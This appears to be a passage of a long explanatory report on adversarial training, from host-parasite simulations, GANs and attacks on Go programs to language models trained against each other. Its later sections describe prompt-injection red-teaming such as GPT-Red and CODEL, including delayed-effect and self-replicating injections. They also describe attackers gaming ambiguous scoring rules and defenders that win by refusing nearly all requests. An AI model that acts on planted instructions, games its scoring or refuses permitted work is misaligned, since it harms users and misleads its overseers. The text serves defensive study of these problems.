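| Low (λ = 0.5) | Yes | Hosts split into two groups, then become generalists |

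In the second case, the host population is varied and wins about half its contests, but no host has learned to play the whole game. Each is extremely vulnerable to one result of the toss. A parasite that becomes more predictable loses to one group of hosts, so the parasites stay near an even mix.

Low virulence breaks this arrangement because it favours parasites that win half as often as the best parasite. Parasites that win half their contests are then too successful to be favoured, so parasites that are somewhat easier to beat take over. Hosts can then succeed without specialising, so generalists spread.

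Cartlidge and Bullock designed the game to produce these effects and again show typical runs, so their results demonstrate a mechanism but not how common it is. The game also shows that no single virulence setting is best in every case, since the value that produced generalists here left the counting-ones players at 75.

### Which conditions hold outside simulations

Disengagement is more likely when one side has a built-in advantage, when populations are small, and when each player meets few opponents. Suppose only one of 25 parasites is beatable. If each of 25 hosts meets five random parasites, the chance that no host meets the beatable one is about 0.4%, compared with 36% if each host meets only one.

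In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock found signs of the same effect when they evolved sorting networks for lists of 13 numbers. Moderate virulence helped considerably with populations of 25, less with 50, and less still with 100. This pattern is consistent with moderate virulence working by preventing disengagement, though the researchers call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

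Population size matters less if players meet only their neighbours. When Cartlidge restricted sorting networks in this way, lower virulence helped even in populations of 225. This was probably because the same families of networks and test lists kept meeting, so the lists could specialise against a few local weaknesses.

Of the three conditions, a built-in advantage is probably the most common between real attackers and defenders. A new tool can put either side far ahead, at least temporarily. Population sizes vary more. A laboratory that trains one attacker against one defender has two populations of one, and if it records only wins and losses, it can easily lose the training signal. A spammer can send many versions of a message to many mail providers, and some version will probably get through somewhere. But if all the providers buy the same filter, the spammer effectively faces a single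 opponent.

Unlike a drifting population, a losing spammer remembers what worked before and can copy a rival's method or buy a better tool. The hosts in the counting game needed an extremely lucky set of mutations to close a gap of about 25 ones, but a spammer might close a comparable gap in a day by buying a tool. A long period without successful attacks may therefore end abruptly.

Nobody can make real attackers follow a rule that rewards them for losing a quarter of their contests, but some may hold back for their own reasons. A thief who takes small sums to avoid notice may, like the milder myxoma strains, do better over time than one who takes everything at once.

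The winning side may be more likely to drift. If a filter catches all current spam, its owner can't use that spam to choose between two new versions, because both will probably catch all of it. If the owner picks the cheaper one, the filter may be weaker when the next spammer arrives than it was when the last one gave up.

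## Neural networks trained against each other

Most of the simulated players described so far improved through random mutation and selection. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent instead. After each batch of results, the training program adjusts each setting in the network slightly, in the direction it calculates would have improved the score. This method has produced programs that beat the best human players at several games. But networks that train against each other cycle through strategies, forget how to beat old opponents and lose variety, much as evolving populations do.

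### Image makers and detectors

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. It consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for fooling it. In theory, the pair reaches equilibrium when the generated images are as varied and realistic as the real ones, so that the discriminator can only guess.

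In practice, early GANs often circled, as the game-theory models predict, or suffered mode collapse. The two problems can occur together. Suppose a generator of handwritten digits produces only sevens because its sevens fool the discriminator. The discriminator learns to rate sevens as probably fake, so the generator switches to ones. The discriminator evaluates one image at a time, so it can't directly penalise the generator for leaving out the other digits.

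In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) observed cycling in an ordinary generator trained on data points arranged in eight clusters around a ring. The generator put nearly all its points in one cluster, moved to another when the discriminator caught up, and never settled. They then had the generator calculate how the discriminator would respond over its next ten updates and favour changes that would still work afterwards. With this change, the generator covered all eight clusters.

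Another experiment in the same study used images that each combined three digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. With a small discriminator, an ordinary generator produced about 31 of the combinations, and one that looked ten updates ahead produced about 327. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than looking ahead did. It raised the ordinary generator's total to 628 and the other's to 817.

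Other researchers stabilised GANs with methods that resemble remedies from simulated evolution. The Wasserstein GAN of 2017 replaced the discriminator's probability with a graded score, so the generator could learn which of its images came closer to looking real even when none fooled the discriminator. Some GANs trained the discriminator on a small archive of earlier generated images. Others averaged the generator's settings over many updates, because the average can settle even while the networks keep cycling. *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) changed the scoring and penalised the discriminator for reacting too sharply to small changes in an image. The resulting GAN covered all 1,000 digit combinations, but training broke down when the penalty was applied only to real images.

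By then, diffusion models had largely replaced GANs for making images. They learn to remove noise from pictures, so they need no opponent.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

A clear example of escalation between neural networks comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Players could push objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

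Nobody rewarded the players for using objects, but they learned to do so anyway.

| Strategy | Total games before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase | Near the start |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
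| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. But the simulation let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, hold on to it and "surf" across the arena.

Later strategies built on earlier ones instead of replacing them. Hiders who locked up the ramps still needed a shelter, because seekers could still chase them. Box surfing continued to work against some hiders, because a small team often didn't have time to lock every box. The sequence stopped because the game had no more useful strategies to find. Baker and colleagues call the range of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that it would go beyond these six.

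Progress also depended on the amount of data per update and the variety of arenas. Training reached the ramp defence in 34 hours with the standard amount of data, but never reached it with a quarter as much. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the arena less.

To test whether the players' skills carried over to other tasks, the researchers retrained them on five new ones. On three of them, the hide-and-seek players did better than both untrained networks and networks trained to explore. Building a shelter around a cylinder was not one of the three, even though hiders had built shelters in millions of games. On that task, the players reached the same final score as untrained networks but learned slightly more slowly. The researchers suggest that the players had learned their skills in a form that was hard to reuse.

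### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II, a video game about building an economy and an army, is harder to learn through self-play because many plans counter one another. An early attack can beat a player who invests in growth, a strong defence can beat the early attack, and a player who invests in growth can overtake one who spends too much on defence. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind described their program AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They found that an agent trained only against its current self could forget how to beat earlier versions and cycle through the same strategies.

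Their solution was a league of 12 agents and saved copies of earlier players. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, trained to beat all the other players. Of their games, 35% were self-play, half were against players from throughout the league's history, and most of the rest were against old opponents they could no longer beat.

The league chose harder opponents more often. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, the league chose that opponent with probability proportional to a power of 1 − x. With a power of two, for example, an agent that beat one opponent 50% of the time and another 90% of the time would meet the first 25 times as often as the second.

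The other nine agents were exploiters. Three, the main exploiters, searched for flaws in the main agents and didn't need to play well against anyone else. The other six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. When a main exploiter won less than 20% of its games, it practised against earlier versions of the main agents, each weighted by x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's win rate against that version. This gives no weight to opponents that the exploiter always or never beats, because it would learn nothing from playing them. The main exploiters were also regularly reset to a network trained to imitate human players, so that each search started afresh.

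An archive of earlier players can only expose weaknesses that one of them exploited, but exploiters keep searching for new ones. In DeepMind's comparisons, adding exploiters made the league stronger. Plain self-play also produced a highly rated agent, but it did much worse against the hardest of its own past versions.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players with every race. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little opportunity to look for its weaknesses, and the ranking shows that it was strong but not that it was hard to exploit.

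### Attacks on KataGo

Researchers searched hard for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up the move KataGo's network would play in any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary played at random at first, so the researchers matched it with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

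The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. After they added a rule to prevent this, a new adversary found the "cyclic" attack. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits, but it lost to human amateurs. Training it took only 14% as much computing as training KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online.

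KataGo's developers then added cyclic positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others: nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and KataGo, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. They trained new adversaries against each of the three defences.

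| Defended program | Wins for a new cyclic adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, also reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them.

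The nine-round contest did not cycle. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had already met, and each new adversary generally did well against earlier versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never met the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the final KataGo. It still beat the final KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits, so some of the defence carried over to a new opponent.

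Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The adversaries changed its size, its position or the stones inside it, and people could defend against each variation about equally easily. The exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

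Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual kind, which specialise in local patterns. It cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24% across 24 games from the original study. But those attacks were fixed, and new adversaries have broken several earlier defences that worked against fixed attacks. In 2026, KataGo adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks.

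### How a program can be both strong and easy to beat

KataGo learns from the positions that arise when it plays itself. Large rings of stones are rare in those games, and because both sides misjudge them in the same way, neither learns to exploit the mistake. If, hypothetically, such a ring decided one game in 10,000, learning to handle it perfectly would raise a player's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for a developer comparing versions by their results to notice.

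Ordinary ratings also don't reveal a weakness that all the rated players share. KataGo's public training site calculates ratings from games between a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but they are all KataGo networks.

Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. But Ju and colleagues found that a conventional network trained only on games between strong human players was also vulnerable. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than who played the games. Adding examples helps, but a ring and its surroundings can be arranged in very many ways, and KataGo doesn't generalise well from one arrangement to another.

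These results also show a limitation of the "spinning top" picture of games, in which cycles become rare at high levels of skill. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues would have been unlikely to find this cycle, because they sampled strategies mostly from programs designed to play well in general, while the adversary is a poor player that wins by exploiting one opponent's mistake.

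A match in July 2026 shows how different the cyclic trick is from ordinary skill. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (Kwon, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game, he protected his lead by closing off space early and playing the endgame precisely. Wang and colleagues' expert, by contrast, used the cyclic trick to win after giving KataGo a nine-stone advantage.

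*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds such weaknesses without training an adversary. It searches directly for a varied set of game situations in which a trained player makes mistakes. This takes less computation than training an adversary for each player tested.

### What a learning opponent adds

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained four defenders to survive as long as possible against an attacker that designed enemy units and sent them down a ten-lane board. Hill did 100 training runs of 500 games each and recorded how often four tactics appeared, then repeated the experiment with one side playing at random.

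| Tactic | Games with the tactic when both sides learned | When the opponent played at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker sends units down both sides | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker sends one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% |

Hill concludes that one side's development stalls when the other stops adapting. But the random opponents were incompetent from the start, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a learning opponent from that of a good one. Training against a frozen copy of a skilled opponent would have separated the two. The counts also measure behaviour rather than ability. Defenders have little reason to spread out if nobody attacks on both sides. Those facing a random attacker survived 216 steps on average, compared with 83 against a learning one.

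Hill also says performance oscillated, with survival times falling whenever the attacker found a new tactic and rising again as the defenders adapted. The published curve is an illustration, not a record of any run, so it is weak evidence for oscillation.

### Old, new and simultaneous opponents

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing opponents for a controller of two simulated wind turbines. A turbine slows the air behind it, so turning the front one slightly away from the wind can increase the pair's total output. An adversary tried to prevent this by falsifying the controller's measurements of wind, power and turbine position, within set limits.

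One controller trained against only the latest adversary in each round. Another trained against a random selection from all earlier adversaries, plus ordinary random errors. In a third version, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

The researchers then selected the best controller from each method and tested it against the strongest adversaries from all three. The controller trained against only the latest adversary did best, producing 7.9% more power in its worst case than turbines that simply faced the wind. A controller trained only with random errors lost 39% in its worst case, even though random and adversarial errors had the same limits on bias. Random errors rarely combine in the most damaging way, so they are a poor substitute for an adversary that searches for such combinations.

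The success of training against only the latest adversary contradicts the evidence in favour of archives less than it seems to. The winning controller came from round seven, and others from the same sequence could no longer handle random errors or even accurate measurements. The controllers trained against all past adversaries did better in those ordinary conditions in nearly every round, though after round eight they too could no longer use accurate measurements. When both sides learned at once, the adversary came to dominate.

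Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs and would almost certainly differ with other random starting points, so their comparison can't establish which method is best. It does show that the latest version may not be the strongest, which is why a developer should save and test every version.

### Fixed rules, cheap games and clear winners

Researchers can score the contests in this section automatically, although GANs are a partial exception. In Go, the rules determine who won. In the wind-farm study, the simulator calculated the controller's score from the true power output, so an adversary could falsify the controller's measurements but not its score. A GAN's discriminator both competes with the generator and scores its images, so researchers need a separate measure, such as the number of digit combinations, to tell whether the images are improving.

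When simulation takes few resources, a losing side has time to catch up. The hide-and-seek players had trained for about 91 billion time steps before the seekers learned to surf on boxes. Wang and colleagues' adversary could also lose many games to early versions of KataGo and keep training. If each loss had used up resources needed to continue, both searches might have ended long before they succeeded.

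Fixed rules keep old skills useful, which helps progress accumulate. A shelter that worked in one game of hide-and-seek would still work in the next, unless the seekers had learned something new. But fixed rules also leave old weaknesses exploitable. An adversary trained only against KataGo won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. If the rules allow only a limited number of useful strategies, as in hide-and-seek, escalation stops once the players have found them all, unless someone adds objects or otherwise changes the game.

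## Language models trained against each other

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can compete through the code they write or by trying to manipulate one another with text. A contest between pieces of code can have fixed rules and a clear winner, as Go does. When one model tries to manipulate another, somebody has to judge whether the attempt succeeded, and the target can protect itself by refusing to do anything useful.

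### Programs that fight over memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, takes place in the memory of a simulated computer. Players write short programs called warriors, and the computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, usually by overwriting their code. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions across the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

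*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. The model wrote and modified the warriors, replacing the random mutations used in earlier simulations, but did not itself learn. A search program kept the versions that scored well.

At each moment in a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5. A loser that survives longer gets more points, so even one-sided battles help tell better warriors from worse ones.

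The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied 96.3% of these opponents. But each one defeated or tied only 27.9% on average, which suggests that most had adapted to the one opponent they trained against.

The next experiment had many rounds and started from 96 different human-written warriors. Each round searched for a new warrior that did well against earlier winners, which no longer changed. Some runs used only the previous winner as an opponent, and others up to ten past winners. The researchers then tested the winners against 317 held-out human-written warriors.

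Over the rounds, winners could defeat or tie with a growing share of these outside opponents, even in runs where new warriors faced only the latest winner. Those runs still kept information from earlier rounds, though, because each search started from a collection that included all the earlier winners.

Using ten past winners as opponents instead of one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets among the winners by 77%. The runs with a single opponent had many more cycles but still made progress, like the player in Funes and Pujals's two-number game.

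Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, with increasingly similar results against the 317 opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. Some of this may reflect strength, since warriors that beat most opponents have similar records. It also fits the spinning-top picture, in which there are fewer distinct ways to play at higher levels of skill. The tendency was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

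Change also slowed within each run. The researchers partly expected this, because by the tenth round the newest winner is only one of ten opponents and has little effect on the scores. A slowdown in a contest with a growing archive is therefore poor evidence that the players are close to the best possible strategy.

### The GPT-Red training loop

OpenAI has trained models against each other on a much larger scale. The training focused on prompt injection, in which text tricks a model into following instructions it should ignore. The text can come from the user (a direct attack) or from something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page (an indirect attack).

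Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how an attacking model and several defending models learned together. For an indirect attack, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
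3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender a limited number of times, and revises it. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not change. These earn nothing.
5. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task.
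6. The program updates both models.

The researchers studied the dynamics in smaller runs, where the defender had to follow certain rules and the attacker tried to make it break them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves its goal, repeatedly rose and then dipped as the attacker found a type of attack, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attacks appeared early, and some of the more complex ones emerged only late in training.

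Cycling could produce a similar curve. To check whether the attacker was forgetting old skills, the researchers tested saved versions of it against saved versions of the defender from throughout the run, much like the master tournaments in simulated evolution. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. The defender also became fairly steadily more resistant to attacks from outside the contest. Both sides were therefore improving, and the dips came from new attacks losing their novelty, with no sign that the attacker was returning to old ones.

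Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more resistant than those that trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test and revise its attacks before submitting them.

For the full-scale run, OpenAI started GPT-Red as a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The run used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage (training from rewards) of a production model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

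### From the loop to released models

The models that OpenAI releases learn from this contest indirectly. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red was no longer learning by then. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models. Released models and attackers therefore adapt to each other from one release to the next, more slowly than the models in the contest, which adapt after every batch of results.

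GPT-5.6 became much harder to attack. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded. OpenAI also kept some attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all attacks on programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the set. The protection therefore extended to harder and unfamiliar attacks, but it was much less complete than in the competition scenarios.

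The competition test was fairly demanding, because GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6 and could try out and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red's training was over. KataGo's defences also stopped the original adversary almost completely, but new adversaries then broke them. The equivalent test here would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how far the attack success rate recovers.

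OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except those for direct attacks on Sol, which come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Test | Attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success against GPT-6 Astra |
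|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct attacks, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's own indirect tests, but only by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%, in the test by Gray Swan, a security company that collected 1,810 attacks in its own online arena. The two measures differ because Gray Swan's counts repeated attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a factor of 3.5. Astra therefore improved against attacks from outside OpenAI's loop, but by much less. Part of the internal gain may be specific to the way GPT-Red attacks, although the tests also use different tasks.

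Newer models are not always much more resistant to indirect injection. The score in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.23% than to Astra's 99.79%.

Unlike the hide-and-seek players, the attackers have not run out of strategies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found attacks that spread by themselves in simulations, because agents that read them copied them into their own e-mails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train future models against these attacks too. A near-perfect score on existing tests is weak evidence that a model would resist an attack nobody had thought to include.

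### Freezing one side at a time

OpenAI changes many things between releases, so smaller experiments show more clearly what each side's learning contributes. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained small, openly available models to resist indirect attacks. The attacker was a search program that used another language model to write the attacks. That model stayed fixed, but the program recorded which approaches had worked and concentrated on them.

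The program also favoured attacks with a delayed effect, where the defender behaves normally for several steps before doing anything harmful. It scored each approach by multiplying the share of successful attempts by the average delay (scaled from 0 to 1), then adding a bonus for approaches it had rarely tried. If one approach works in six attempts out of ten with a delay of 0.2, it scores 0.12 before the bonus. Another that works in three out of ten with a delay of 0.6 scores 0.18, so the program develops the second one further, although it succeeds half as often.

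Yang and colleagues had evidence for rewarding attacks that delay the harmful step. They rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand so that the harmful step came later, without changing the goals. The success rate rose from 6% to 21% against one existing defence, from 8% to 54% against a second, and from 15% to 33% against a third. The defences had apparently learned to recognise abrupt attacks rather than harmful goals.

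The researchers then compared what happened when both sides adapted and when one of them stayed frozen.

| Who adapted | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then falling to 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

In the final comparison on a standard set of tasks, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against the defender trained on fixed attacks, compared with 4.2% against the defender whose attacker had kept searching. Training on fixed attacks had brought the success rate down sooner and further, but the defender's perfect record in training did not carry over to the standard tasks.

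The second defender's progress also had limits. In two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face, 8.1% and 12.4% succeeded against it. Those were the lowest rates among the defences tested, but two to three times the defender's rate on the standard tasks.

The contest was also uneven. Training changed the defending model, while the attacker could only search for better ways to use a model that stayed the same. By the tenth round, about 97% of attacks failed, which left the attacker few successes to build on. With more rounds, the pair might have disengaged. The falling success rate also doesn't show whether the attacker was getting better. The run with a frozen defender shows that the attacker could improve when the defender didn't change, but not that it kept improving as the defender adapted.

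### One model in both roles

A laboratory can also use the same model as attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender. The model then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. A separate model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

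Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

The theorem does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and learners in zero-sum games often circle around one instead. In the theorem, "safe" means whatever the judge accepts. The actual training also included extra rewards that the theorem leaves out.

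The defender did badly at first, then improved steadily as the attacker's success declined. A defender trained only on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them but did worse elsewhere, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Against a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a set of disguised harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time before any of this training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play.

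A more capable outside attacker was much harder to stop. Two other language models, which planned and carried out attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the Qwen model in 76% of cases before self-play and 66% afterwards. The gains from self-play carried over only weakly to an opponent whose tactics had not appeared in that training.

### How opponents affect the variety of attacks

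An attacker that trains against a frozen defender gains little by looking further once it finds an attack that works. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics and found that such an attacker used a single tactic 86.3% of the time. When the defender learned too, no tactic was used more than 30% of the time. A count that gives less weight to rarely used tactics rose from 1.9 with the frozen defender to 4.6 with the learning one.

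Late in training, the attacker with the frozen defender also kept the intent of the request it was rewriting only about 60% of the time, although its instructions required it to do so. By changing the intent, it won more often but did not cover the range of requests that the researchers wanted to test.

An attacker can settle on a narrow class of attacks even when its opponent learns, as often happened when Wallace and colleagues used a single learning defender in preliminary runs. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because an attack that beat one might fail against another. In one demonstration, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders learned to probe each for its own weaknesses, and many of the attacks it found did not transfer well between defenders. Using varied opponents can therefore partly make up for their inability to learn.

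The two studies differ on whether one learning defender is enough, but they also measured different things. Liu and colleagues' attacker had 26,000 requests to rewrite and was rewarded for preserving their intent, and both may have encouraged variety. Even so, 4.6 tactics out of 35 is not many. Self-play produced the least varied attacks of all when the model could not reason privately before writing, so the opponent was only one of several influences on variety.

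AlphaStar's league dealt with a similar problem by adding players trained only to find weaknesses. A laboratory that trains language models can often get varied opponents more cheaply by using its old models as defenders.

### Defenders that win by refusing

Unlike a Go program, which can't avoid losing by declining to move, a language model can avoid nearly every attack by refusing to help. If the rewards counted only successful attacks, the defender could easily win this way. Training would then settle into a stable but mediocre state in which the defender was safe but useless and the attacker had nothing left to exploit.

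Liu and colleagues tested an existing safety method for comparison. It made a Llama model almost completely resistant to harmful requests, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 92.4%.

Researchers prevent this by designing rewards that discourage unnecessary refusals. In Liu and colleagues' contest, the attacker also wins if it makes a harmless request look so harmful that the defender refuses it. Yang and colleagues gave the defender points for advancing the user's task, separately from its points for resisting attacks. When they removed the task points, the defender safely completed 49% of tasks under attack, down from 83%.

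A model's other abilities can decline without any refusals. In one version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-play made the 14-billion-parameter model safer, but its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training brought the win rate back to 38% but slightly weakened the model's resistance to most kinds of attack. A falling attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how much useful work the defender still does.

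### A proposal for whole populations

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes a contest to address both narrow attacks and excessive refusal. A population of attacking strategies would face a population of defences, and each attack or defence would receive a score combining its results against every member of the other population. The populations would take turns evolving, with one staying fixed while the other evolved.

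Attackers would aim both to succeed and to avoid detection, while defenders would aim both to block attacks and to accept harmless requests. The method would keep every strategy that no other strategy beats on all of its side's aims, rather than adding those aims into one score, so a cautious defence and a permissive one could both be kept.

Raj and Deb also suggest measuring how much each side loses through competition. In a hypothetical case where attacks succeed 90% of the time against an undefended model but 20% of the time after both sides have evolved, the attackers have lost 70 percentage points. Comparing this with a similar figure for the defenders would show which side was under more pressure. However, equal losses could also come from a mediocre stable state.

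The proposal comes from simulated wargames, and Raj and Deb have not yet tried it on language models. The computation required is an obvious obstacle. With 100 strategies on each side, every generation needs 10,000 contests, each requiring at least one response from a language model. Raj and Deb suggest testing against a sample of opponents or predicting some results, but both would bring back part of the problem that full testing is meant to solve.

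Raj and Deb expect taking turns to keep the two populations adapting to each other. In the spam game, though, taking turns only kept the two sides circling at a nearly constant distance from equilibrium. Scoring against every opponent is more promising, provided the populations stay varied. They leave open whether the process would remain stable with many populations that update on different schedules, as independent attackers and defenders on the internet would.

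### How far this counts as escalation

Kumar and colleagues' warriors improved against outside opponents, but the earlier winners were frozen, so only the newest warrior adapted at any given time. The GPT-Red experiments come closer to escalation. Later attackers beat old and new defenders more often, the finished attacker succeeded in unfamiliar settings, and the defenders became more resistant to attacks they had not trained on.

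This training differs from the arms races in Richardson's model because OpenAI sets both sides' budgets, chooses the defenders, decides what counts as a success, and ends the training. The contest can't keep escalating unless the company continues to fund it.

Much of the ability on both sides also comes from outside the contest. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so it could already write, program and plan when its training began. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a programming agent. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. The contest thus added a specialised skill to the general ability GPT-Red already had.

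The same caution applies to the defenders, because each new release differs from the last in many ways besides its training against attacks. But general ability alone doesn't explain their resistance. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna had the lowest score on OpenAI's test of professional health questions, yet indirect attacks succeeded against it least often, at 2.94%.

Some of the attackers' apparent progress may come from how attacks are scored. In the smaller runs, attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules so that a reasonable answer counted as a violation. This raises the attack success rate without making the attacker more dangerous.

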